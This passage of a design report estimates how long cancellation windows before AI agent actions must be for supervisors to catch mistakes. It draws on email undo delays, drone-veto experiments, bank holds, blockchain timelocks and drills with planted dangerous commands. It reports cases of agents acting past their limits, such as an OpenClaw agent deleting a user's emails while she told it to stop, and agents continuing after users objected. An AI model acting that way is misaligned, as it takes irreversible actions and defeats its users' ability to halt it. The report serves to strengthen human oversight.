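Accounts of where the five seconds came from differ slightly. Leggett said he and others had a theory that five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. According to APH Networks' *Take it back*, the product manager Keith Coleman said internal testing had shown that five seconds was a suitable compromise between rescuing messages and slowing conversations. Both could be true if the tests came after the theory. Neither account gives the number of people who took part in the tests or the share of their mistakes they caught.

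Coleman also told Slate that any further options would be closer to 10 seconds than 10 minutes, because people don't like their email to be slow. Google therefore seems to have based the limit more on users' patience than on the time they need. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* still gives five seconds as the default, and Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists choices of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. Google doesn't appear to have published how often people use any of these options.

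Gmail sends the message when the time runs out, even if the user's browser has crashed and they can no longer click undo. A feature that recalls messages after they are sent would be harder to build. Coleman said Google couldn't retrieve a message from another company's mail system, but might be able to retrieve one sent between two Gmail users if the recipient hadn't read it yet.

### The ten-second timer on Facebook posts

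Researchers who wanted to prevent regrettable Facebook posts tried a slightly longer pause. They first ran a pilot with 21 active users in the summer of 2012. A browser extension recorded each person's posts for about 11 days without changing anything, then added one of three features for about 12 days:

- A timer held each post for 10 seconds, with buttons to cancel it, edit it or publish it at once.
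- A second version combined a countdown with a notice such as "Other people may perceive your post as negative."
- A third version had no countdown, but showed the pictures of five people who would be able to see the post.

Participants wrote 1,209 posts and comments during the pilot. The researchers reported individual cases of editing and cancelling instead of an overall rate, and they ran no statistical tests because the groups were small.

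Of the four people interviewed from the timer group, two women mostly used the delay to improve their wording. One man said he toned down angry posts, cancelled some and posted less often, but the log showed no change in how often he posted. Another man cancelled several posts that he decided were unnecessary. He made over seven fewer posts a day than before, and his posts on sensitive subjects fell from ten to none.

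A technical fault may explain part of the fall in that last result. It stopped some posts from appearing, and the same man complained that the application was "eating" his. A timer can also discourage people from posting at all, which would not show up in a count of cancelled posts.

Some people skipped the pause. One participant was warned that her post might seem negative, disagreed, and pressed the button to publish at once. The shop's manager could likewise press a button to release a batch early, especially after hundreds of harmless batches.

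A larger field trial followed 28 users for six weeks. They found the delay both helpful and annoying, while reminders of who would see a post prevented some unintended disclosures without much burden. In an alert about an agent's email, showing the recipients clearly may likewise help more than adding ten seconds to the delay.

Twitter had better data on how often people change their minds, but it came from a prompt with no countdown. In a six-week randomised experiment by Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, the site asked people to reconsider replies that its software had flagged as likely to be offensive. People cancelled 9% of those replies and revised 22%. Some would probably have done so without the prompt, so its effect was smaller than these figures. The rates would also be far too high for ordinary messages, because they cover only flagged replies.

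### Why authors need less time than supervisors

People who have just written an email are still at the screen and often realize they made a mistake without rereading it. But the manager, as section 1 noted, has to work out the situation from the alert. An average reader gets through about 20 words in five seconds, which is half the length of the notice in section 3.

The table uses the estimates from section 3 to show the share of cancellations that would arrive in time. It assumes that the alert arrives at once, the manager is already watching, and the required time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 seconds.

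| Delay | In time if σ is 0.5 | In time if σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.3% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 8% | 24% |
| 30 seconds | 79% | 66% |
| 60 seconds | 99% | 86% |

Gmail's default would therefore be almost useless to this manager, and even its longest setting would be too short in a fifth to a third of cases. These figures include only mistakes that the manager recognises.

The difference is smaller when the agent acts within seconds of the manager's instruction. The manager is still thinking about the 300 late parcels and may notice the 5,000 almost as quickly as an author would notice a wrong name.

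### Time limits for vetoing a drone's action

Experiments with simulated drones come closer to the manager's situation, because the operators supervise actions that a machine has chosen. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four drones with a list of targets to destroy. For three of them, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action, and it showed a countdown up to 30 seconds before it acted. The other nine gave the commands themselves, with varying amounts of help from the software.

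Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one calm and one busy. Occasionally, a chat message removed a target from the list. An operator with the veto had to remember the removal when that target later appeared in the countdown box, much as the manager has to remember that the apology was for 300 customers.

The calm session nominally had two such removals and the busy one had three, which gave the whole group 24 and 36 chances to destroy a wrong target. The group destroyed one wrong target in the calm session (4%) and seven in the busy one (19%), a statistically significant difference. The count doesn't show whether anyone with the veto tried to use it but was too late.

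The three people with the veto scored best on questions about what was currently happening, perhaps because they had less to do. They still destroyed more wrong targets than the people who had moderate help. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as a sign of automation bias, in which people accept a computer's choice without looking for evidence against it. They suggest that a veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even if it works for reconnaissance.

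The evidence for this interpretation is weak. The differences between the designs were not statistically significant, and only three people tested each design. Those who had the least help and fired every weapon themselves also destroyed more wrong targets than those with moderate help, and automation bias can't explain their errors. The evidence that a busy session had an effect is stronger. Two earlier experiments reviewed by Cummings and Mitchell also leave it unclear whether a veto is worse than an approval request. In the first, operators did best when the software waited for their consent, but the second found no difference.

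Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, timed 24 US Air Force Academy cadets as they accepted or rejected new routes that a computer proposed for simulated drones. The judgement was simple, as cadets were to accept a route unless it entered a threat area or crossed another drone's path. They took 6.1 seconds on average to decide with three drones and 7.7 seconds with five.

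These were approval requests, but the times can help estimate how a veto limit would perform. If the times with five drones were lognormal, about 22% of decisions would take longer than 10 seconds, whether σ is 0.5 or 1. Between about 0.1% and 3% would take longer than 30 seconds, depending on σ. All the cadets had practised until they made no mistakes, so the manager would probably need longer.

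The same cadets also had a task with a real time limit. When a light turned yellow, they had 10 seconds to click on it and copy a short number. They did this correctly 91% of the time with three drones but 71% with five, so failures roughly tripled. Some of these may have been typing errors. The light also ranked fourth among the cadets' priorities, below tasks such as checking routes, so they may have sensibly left it until last, as a manager serving a customer would with an alert.

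Neither Cummings and Mitchell nor Nelson and colleagues varied the time limit, so their experiments can't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

More automation can also increase the time people need. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, review a series of US Air Force simulations. In one, operators took longer to choose routes when the software did most of the work, because they knew it was imperfect and checked its suggestions. Later experiments varied the share of the work that the software did in each of two consecutive tasks. People worked faster when its share was similar in both, and when it differed they sometimes acted on a mistaken idea of what the software was set to do.

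If the agent waits for approval before giving refunds but sends emails after 60 seconds, a busy manager may forget the difference and assume that emails also wait for approval. That mistake could harm the shop, so the agent should state in each alert what will happen if nobody responds.

### Bank holds on suspicious payments

Banks use much longer delays, but only for a few payments or account changes. UK banks normally have to complete a customer's outgoing payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the law has let them take up to three more business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. After that, they have to pay or refuse.

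The stated purpose of the hold is to give the bank time to contact the customer or the police. Fraudsters often persuade people to make the payment themselves, so the customer may see nothing wrong with it. The detection rate (section 2) is therefore low, and waiting does little to raise it unless the bank tells the customer something new. This makes the bank's staff as important as the length of the hold.

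The limit is set in business days, so a weekend doesn't use up two days of the hold on a payment ordered on Friday evening. The clock in section 7 works similarly, counting only the hours when the manager is there. There is little public evidence on how many customers change their minds during a hold, or whether three extra days work better than one.

Singapore's banks delay a step before payment, the activation of a new digital token, which is the phone feature that authorises payments. They agreed in January 2022 to wait at least 12 hours before activating one, after phishing messages cost customers of the bank OCBC about S$13.7 million in late 2021. The delay stops a thief with a stolen password from using a new phone at once, and gives the real customer time to see a notification and call the bank. Twelve hours is longer than most people sleep, so even a customer who is asleep when the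 notification arrives will usually have time to respond. The delay is a small burden on honest customers because they rarely set up a new phone.

### Timelocks and dispute periods on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, and programs called smart contracts can hold and move money on it. A timelock is a rule in a smart contract that delays an approved change or payment. These delays often last for days because a transaction may be impossible to reverse.

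Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, lets holders of its token vote on changes to its code. An approved change then waits at least two days before it takes effect. Delays like this, called timelocks, usually exist so that users can inspect a change and withdraw their money if they object. Most of the people watching can't cancel the change.

In September 2021, the token holders approved a change with an error that paid some users far too much. Nobody found the error during the vote or the two-day timelock, although two days was long enough to read the code. Users noticed the overpayments soon after the change took effect, but a repair had to go through the same process, which took about a week. Tokens worth about $80 million were at risk at first, and more later. The timelock made the damage worse by delaying the repair, as in section 7's example of the faulty production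 line.

An earlier delay did allow a rescue. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and moved about 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency) into a separate fund. The contract's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for at least 27 days.

People noticed the theft within hours but needed weeks to agree on what to do, so a delay of an hour or even a day would have been far too short. The attacker still had not withdrawn the money on 20 July, 33 days after the attack, when most of the community adopted a change to Ethereum itself that returned it to investors. Some users rejected the change and kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

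Optimistic rollups process transactions away from the main blockchain, post the results to it, and then delay accepting them so that software can check them. The system accepts a result unless someone proves it wrong within a dispute period, which is about a week on Optimism and Arbitrum, two of the largest rollups. Anyone can run a program that checks the results, and one honest checker is enough to get a wrong result rejected.

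Checking a result takes far less than a week. The delay is that long mainly so that a challenge can still get through if attackers block or delay it for several days. Its length is based on a judgement about how long such an attack might last. Genuine disputes have been rare, so there is little evidence to test that judgement.

### Countdowns in AI agent products

Octocom's customer-service agent can wait from 0 to 10,080 minutes (seven days) before it sends an email, according to Octocom's *set_message_sending_delay*. The delay applies only to email, so replies on other channels go out at once.

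The delay is mainly meant to help the customer. If the customer writes again before the reply is sent, the agent discards that reply and writes another that accounts for the new message. Staff can also stop a waiting reply by taking over the conversation.

Octocom gives an example in which software checks whether a customer is threatening legal action or a chargeback, and if so holds the reply for 60 minutes so that a person can review it or the customer can cool off. The example code doesn't alert anyone, so a shop that copied it would have to add an alert. If the check fails, the code also appears to treat the result as "no threat", so the reply wouldn't get the extra hold.

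The page gives no basis for the 60 minutes or for the seven-day maximum. In section 7's example, 73% of one-hour holds would end before anyone returned. In another example, Octocom removes the delay for the most valued customers so they get instant replies, though these may be the customers a shop least wants to send a mistake to.

HiveMQ's agents, described in section 7, continue by default after 5 minutes without an answer, which is 60 times as long as Gmail's default.

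*Time-Delayed Execution*, advice for designers from AI Design Patterns, suggests countdowns of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or several minutes before an agent sends an email, commits code or charges a payment. It gives no evidence for these lengths. It credits Gmail's undo feature with popularizing the idea and describes the idea as directly suited to agents. The general idea may suit agents, but five seconds is long enough only for people cancelling something they wrote themselves.

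### Lengths, watchers and evidence

| Window | Length | Intended watcher | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's undo send | 5 to 30 seconds | The author | A designer's theory and internal tests without published figures |
| Facebook timer | 10 seconds | The author | Individual cases of editing and cancelling in a small pilot |
| Veto in Cummings and Mitchell | Up to 30 seconds | A trained operator at the screen | Three people, who still destroyed some wrong targets |
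| HiveMQ's default | 5 minutes | Staff on duty | In section 7's example, about 76% of windows would end before anyone returned |
| Octocom's email delay | 60 minutes in one example, 7 days at most | The customer or a reviewer | No basis given for either length |
| New digital tokens in Singapore | At least 12 hours | The account holder | Little public evidence on the choice of length |
| UK payment holds | Up to 3 extra business days | Bank staff and the customer | Little public evidence on how many customers change their minds |
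| Compound's timelock | At least 2 days | Users and token holders | Missed a costly error in 2021 and delayed its repair |
| Optimistic rollups | About 7 days | Checking software | Few genuine disputes so far |
| The DAO's withdrawal delay | At least 27 days | Nobody in particular | Allowed a rescue in 2016, after 33 days |

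## Making a shorter delay sufficient, with three worked cases

Gmail's five-second delay is long enough for an email's author, who has already read the message and decided to send it. The shop can shorten the delay its manager needs by moving some of the reading and deciding to before or after the delay. Several designs do this, and each can fail in a different way.

### Hold buttons

A hold button stops the countdown, so the manager only has to notice that something may be wrong and press it before the time runs out. The manager can then read the alert, check the orders and decide without a deadline.

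For the shop's notice, this takes about 4 seconds by section 3's estimates: 1 to react, 2 to read as far as the number of recipients and 1 to press. If 4 seconds is the median and σ is 1, the 95th percentile is about 21 seconds. A manager who has to finish deciding within the window needs 104 seconds. In both cases, delivering the alert and stopping the batch takes another 10 seconds.

The hold button doesn't allow a shorter delay if the manager presses it only once sure that 5,000 is wrong, because the manager still has to decide before the deadline. The shop should therefore tell its managers to hold a batch whenever they are in doubt, and explain that holding a good batch does very little harm.

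A manager may also fall into the opposite habit of pressing hold by reflex, going back to the invoices and never looking at the batch again. The 300 customers with late parcels then never receive the apology. Giving the hold its own time limit helps. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording and controlling what agents do, treats a held action as rejected if nobody answers before a configured limit. The shop could remind the manager after ten minutes and drop the batch at the end of the day, with a message saying so.

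A held action also needs a fresh check before it goes out, as section 7 noted. In the same design, the system checks an approved action again because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a similar control layer, in which a person's approval makes the system re-evaluate the action instead of triggering it directly.

The worst failure is a hold that doesn't stop the agent from acting. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she said so. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost that instruction. In the screenshots that Willison describes, the agent keeps issuing deletion commands from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m. while she tells it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the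 computer it was working on.

Yue's messages went to the agent, which could ignore them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 42 of 695 coded failures involved a stop or handoff that didn't work, and in 25 of those the agent carried on, or did more of the same, after the user objected. A hold button therefore has to act directly on the mail tool, or whatever else carries out the action, and it has to work from the phone where the manager reads the alert.

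### Staged notices

With a single alert, a busy person has to stop one task, understand another and act, all at once. People often switch tasks more gradually. In a simulator study of 19 drivers, Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues found that drivers often returned to driving in several steps instead of simply dropping what they were doing. Staged notices follow this pattern by giving information first, then a warning, then a final call.

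*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested such a sequence with 32 people in a driving simulator. The car could drive itself on the freeway but not beyond the exit, so the time when the driver would have to take over was predictable well in advance. Some takeover requests came in a single stage, and others in three: information, warning and command. The notices used speech, moving images or both.

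With the staged requests, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over sooner after the request and spent less time preparing. They were also better prepared mentally, trusted the system more and reported less workload. The benefit was largest for women and for drivers who did nothing until the command stage. The result for drivers who waited matters most for cancellation windows, because it suggests that early notices help even people who seem to ignore them.

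An earlier conference paper, *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023), explains why a long warning needs stages. Researchers had recommended giving drivers up to 60 seconds' notice, but drivers given that much time may misjudge the urgency. Staged requests made them less likely to switch back and forth between the road and their other activity. Both experiments had 32 participants leaving a freeway, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

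Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested a two-stage version in *Beyond mere take-over requests*. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, their simulated car asked drivers to watch the road. Seven seconds later, if pedestrians had appeared, it told them to take over. For comparison, the same drivers used a system that gave only the takeover request, 5 seconds before a collision.

| Average for 38 drivers | Takeover request only | With an earlier request to watch |
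|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel | 2.64 s after the takeover request | 0.38 s before it |
| Start of braking | 2.30 s after it | 1.86 s after it |
| Closest approach to a collision | 2.56 s away | 2.83 s away |

Drivers who got the early request put their hands back on the wheel 3 seconds sooner but braked less than half a second sooner. They also had 12 seconds in total instead of 5, so part of the gain may come from the extra time rather than the staging. With staging, drivers braked needlessly in only 1 of 114 approaches where no pedestrian appeared.

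The same experiment showed the main danger, which is that people come to rely on the final warning. On a last drive, the car asked the drivers to watch the road, but when pedestrians stepped out, it gave no takeover request. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said they had been relying on the request. A manager who gets used to a final call may likewise see 5,000 recipients and wait for the call before treating the number as a problem. If the call then fails to arrive, the batch goes out, so the mail tool should send nothing until it has confirmation that the final call reached the manager's device.

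Early notices may also lose their effect if they usually lead to nothing. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, raise this concern about requests to watch the road, and nearly all of the shop's notices would lead to nothing. Sending three notices for every batch would also triple the number of alerts. The shop could make the first one silent and send the others only if the manager hasn't opened it.

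### Alerts while the agent is still working

The agent chooses the recipients before it finishes drafting the apology. If the alert goes out as soon as it has chosen them, and drafting takes two minutes, the manager gets two more minutes to cancel without a longer delay.

Robots offer a test of this idea. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) had 33 people tell a robot to put one object on another and say "stop" if it made a mistake. The robot always looked at its next target before it moved. In half the trials, the eyes displayed on a screen in its head also showed a mirror image of that target. With the image, people stopped mistakes an average of 9.47 seconds after the robot started its task, compared with 10.32 seconds without it.

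The gain could have been far larger. When the robot was about to use the wrong plate, a few people stopped it roughly 10 seconds earlier than anyone did without the images. Most also seemed to notice the wrong target early, but waited for the arm to move before they spoke, probably because they had been told not to interrupt correct actions. Early information shortens the required time only if people are willing to act on it. A hold button should make that easier, because pressing it commits them to nothing.

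Letting people watch the agent is a weaker form of early alert. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running record illegible, and one regularly missed the end of a task while watching for it.

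Pu and colleagues then built a side panel that picks out decisions the agent has made without being asked. In a trial with 16 people, it helped them notice what they had left out of their instructions, though it also increased their mental workload. For the shop, such a panel might show "recipients: all customers" as soon as the agent makes that choice.

People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single step. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A person may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so these figures don't show that users catch more dangerous actions at the planning stage.

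An early alert fails when the plan changes after the manager has checked it. The manager might approve a list of 300 before the agent finds an error and rebuilds the list with 5,000. The mail tool should compare the final batch with the one in the early alert and, if they differ, send a new alert and start a new window.

### Plain summaries of the effect

Section 3 showed how much time an alert can save by stating the recipients first and repeating the request. Stating the effect concretely may also make people look more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers who work with coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a reliable difference. Developers who read code carefully don't seem to review the commands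 an agent asks to run any more closely than others do.

Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent has changed, was an exception to this pattern. The paper suggests that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. For a command that deletes data, the equivalent would be to show "removes 3 tables with 40,000 customer records" instead of the command itself.

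The mail tool or the database should calculate these figures, because an agent that has misunderstood the request may also misdescribe its action. A summary still shows only what its designer thought to include. If it gives the number of recipients but not the size of the refund, the manager will let through a batch that offers everyone $500 instead of $5.

### Delays that lengthen when the person is busy

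Section 4 described cars that give slower drivers more time. A shop can use a simpler method because it knows how many alerts are already waiting. If judging an alert takes about a minute, the mail tool can add a minute to a new alert's window for each one ahead of it in the queue. The tool can also change how it delivers the alert, since a manager on the telephone may feel a vibration but miss a chime. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022) describes a system that chooses between visual, audible and vibrating warnings according to what a driver is doing, so that fewer go unnoticed.

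If alerts keep arriving faster than the manager can judge them, the windows keep growing. The mail tool should also limit how many windows can be open at once, to five for example, and make the agents wait when that many are open. The software may also misjudge how busy the manager is. If no alerts are waiting, it treats a manager who is serving a customer as idle, so the shop should use such signals only to lengthen the window beyond the tested minimum.

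### A user watching a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent is about to run a command that deletes data, and its user is at the computer. The first estimate needs three inputs, all of them illustrative:

- The user takes a median of 25 seconds to notice the alert, read it, decide and cancel. Section 3 arrived at 17 seconds for a 40-word notice without any time to decide, so this allows 8 seconds for the decision.
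- The spread, σ, is 0.8, between the two values that section 3 used.
- The user is at the screen during 80% of windows.

The 95th percentile is 25 × e^(1.645 × 0.8), or 93 seconds. With a hold button and a median of 4 seconds, it falls to 15 seconds. Without the button, only 26% of cancellations would arrive within 15 seconds.

A 93-second delay is about twice as long as the median turn in Claude Code, so few users would accept it before every command. A 15-second delay seems tolerable if it applies only to commands that are hard to reverse.

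#### The detection rate for dangerous commands

Anthropic measured the detection rate by having 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different.

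The testers caught the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A permission request stays open until it is answered, so the testers had no countdown.

With a delay at the 95th percentile, the chance of cancelling a dangerous command is 0.80 × 0.136 × 0.95, or about 10%. The chance is the same whether the window is 93 seconds or 15 seconds with a hold button, and an endless delay would raise it only to 11%. After 50 requests, the chance falls to about 4%.

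These figures may be too low for people working on their own projects, who have more to lose than a paid tester. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative, an automatic check that replaces most permission requests. But even if real users caught three times as many commands, they would still stop fewer than a third during the window.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, or about 5%. A 15-second window placed after the check would therefore stop about 4% of the remaining dangerous commands. Such a short delay may still be worth having, but the check provides nearly all the protection. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

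### An on-call engineer

Now suppose an agent manages a company's servers and decides at 2 a.m. to delete a database that it judges to be unused. The system pages an engineer who is on call but not at a computer.

Most of the required time is now acknowledgment time. For example, if the median is 4 minutes and σ is 1, the 95th percentile is 4 × e^1.645, or about 21 minutes, which covers only the time until the engineer picks up the phone. If the median were 6 minutes, as it was for the phone messages in section 6, the 95th percentile would be about 31 minutes.

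Next, the engineer has to find out whether anything still uses the database. If this takes a median of 5 minutes with a σ of 0.8 (also illustrative values) and is independent of the acknowledgment time, the method from section 2 gives a 95th percentile of about 32 minutes for the two steps together.

A hold button removes the second step from the window, which brings the delay back to about 21 minutes. This cuts the delay by a third, compared with more than four-fifths for the coding agent's user, because the button doesn't help the engineer wake up sooner. The company could at least let a single tap both acknowledge the page and hold the action, so that the database stays intact even if the engineer falls asleep again.

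A second engineer helps more. If the system pages a colleague after 5 minutes without an answer, and the two miss pages independently, one of them will answer within about 11 minutes in 95% of cases.

The chance of cancelling also depends on how often the engineer sees that the deletion is wrong. The available measurements of this come from other tasks. People caught 54% of a browsing agent's wrong answers in the study described in section 5, and resolved 39% of a coding agent's hidden defects. Assuming the company can reach the engineer in 95% of cases, the chance of cancelling is 0.95 × 0.54 × 0.95, or 49%, with the first rate and 36% with the second. Both rates come from people who were awake and met errors far more often than an on-call engineer does.

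### An agent that runs over the weekend

The shop's agent prepares emails between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, when nobody is in the shop. The shop can delay each email by 64 hours, the full length of that period, or hold it until the manager returns.

Over an ordinary weekend, the 64-hour delay is almost enough. An email from 5 p.m. on Friday goes out at 9 a.m. on Monday, just as the manager arrives, but one from noon on Saturday waits until 4 a.m. on Tuesday. If the agent is equally likely to act at any time while the manager is away, 98% of the windows leave the manager at least an hour to cancel. The windows also close one after another, so even with the 128 waiting alerts from section 7's example, a manager who spends a minute on each and starts with the oldest will meet nearly all the deadlines.

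If a public holiday lengthens the gap to 88 hours, the manager gets an hour or more for only 72% of the windows. During a two-week holiday without cover, this falls to 16%.

An indefinite hold avoids this weakness because it has no time limit. It also delays harmless emails less. Over an ordinary weekend they wait 32 hours on average, compared with 64 hours under the fixed delay unless the manager releases them early. But an email the manager overlooks is never sent, so held emails need to go on a list that someone clears.

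The table summarizes the results for the three cases. It uses the measured 54% for both the engineer and the manager, and treats a manager who has an hour as always in time.

| Case | Delay | Attendance | Detection rate | In time | Chance of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, no hold button | 93 s | 80% | 13.6% | 95% | 10% |
| Coding agent, hold button | 15 s | 80% | 13.6% | 95% | 10% |
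| On-call engineer, no hold button | 32 min | 95% | 54% | 95% | 49% |
| On-call engineer, hold button | 21 min | 95% | 54% | 95% | 49% |
| Ordinary weekend, fixed delay | 64 h | 98% | 54% | 100% | 53% |
| Holiday weekend, fixed delay | 64 h | 72% | 54% | 100% | 39% |
| Either weekend, indefinite hold | Until someone decides | 100% | 54% | 100% | 54% |

The weekend figures are probably too high because a manager who judges 128 alerts in a row on Monday morning is unlikely to catch as many errors in the last fifty as in the first fifty. Grouping similar emails into one alert would help.

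### Drills with planted actions

A company can run drills to replace the assumed values with its own. Asking people how careful they are is a poor substitute. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. Anthropic's testers, a different group, caught only 14% of the dangerous requests.

Anthropic's experiment is a good model for a drill, because the planted command appeared during ordinary work and couldn't do damage whatever the person chose. The shop can do the same by showing the manager an alert for a batch that doesn't exist. It should tell its staff that drills happen, but not when.

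Airports have done this for years by inserting stored images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. This trains security officers and identifies those who miss too much, and many countries require it. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that the inserted images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the exercise less effective. Similarly, if every planted batch goes to exactly 5,000 people, the manager will soon learn to recognise the drill instead of the error, so it's better to copy mistakes that the agent has really made.

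For each drill, the system should record when the alert left, when it arrived, when the manager opened it, and when the manager pressed hold or cancel. It should keep recording after the window closes, so that late cancellations count as late and not as missing. Suppose 100 drills end like this:

- In 20, nobody was there to open the alert.
- In 40, the manager opened it and let the batch through.
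- In 4, the manager cancelled too late.
- In 36, the manager cancelled in time.

Attendance is then 80%, the detection rate is 50% (40 of the 80 alerts that someone opened) and the late rate is 10% (4 of 40). A longer delay could save at most the 4 late cases, while a better alert might save some of the 40 cases in which someone opened the alert but missed the problem. A company that recorded only its successful cancellations would see 36 quick responses and conclude that its process was working well.

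Under the 3/n rule from section 2, it takes about 60 drills in which the person recognises the error, with no late cancellations, to show that the late rate is below 5%. Getting 60 such drills at the attendance and detection rate in this example requires planting about 150 errors. A small shop will take years to plant that many, and until then it should treat its late rate as a rough estimate.

#### What a drill leaves out

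The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to what plant operators do by hand after a fire, calls an action "feasible" if people can do it in time and "reliable" if they dependably do it in time. An operator who succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews succeed at a high rate under varying conditions.

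The guide calls for timed demonstrations, plus extra time to cover what a demonstration can't reproduce. Its examples include smoke, noise, a locked door, a stiff handwheel, and an operator who is on the far side of the plant when the fire starts. An office has milder equivalents, such as a flat phone battery, an expired login or a customer call that runs long. Some of these will turn up if there are enough unannounced drills, but the rest need a margin, and its size is a matter of judgement.

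Companies are most tempted to skip night drills, since nobody likes being woken for a test. Suppose the on-call engineer's median acknowledgment time is 4 minutes by day but 10 at night. A 21-minute delay that is too short for 5% of daytime pages would then be too short for 23% of those at night. The timing of drills should match the timing of the agent's risky actions, so if a third of those actions happen at night, about a third of the drills should too.

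Telling people how they did may also help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may equally explain the improvement. Their confidence in wrong solutions stayed nearly as high as before.

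#### When to measure again

Drill results go out of date. The NRC carries out a new human-factors review when a plant modification changes what operators have to do, in what order, how quickly or under what workload, if the change could affect safety. The equivalent changes for an agent are a new model, new tools, a redesigned alert, a new manager, or more agents sending alerts to the same person.

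People's behavior can also change over time, even when nothing else does. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their early and late reviews, the share they approved rose from 30% to 37%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11% to under 6%. Better code could explain some of this, although the paper compares several agents to check for that. The median time before a review arrived also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, perhaps because work had piled up. Nobody was paging these reviewers, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an on-call engineer would respond, but a delay based on their first few weeks would have been far too short later on.

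Switching to a better agent is also a reason to run new drills. Because the agent makes fewer mistakes, the manager sees bad batches even less often and, based on the evidence in section 5, will probably miss a larger share of them. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot than a batch with 5,000 recipients instead of 300.
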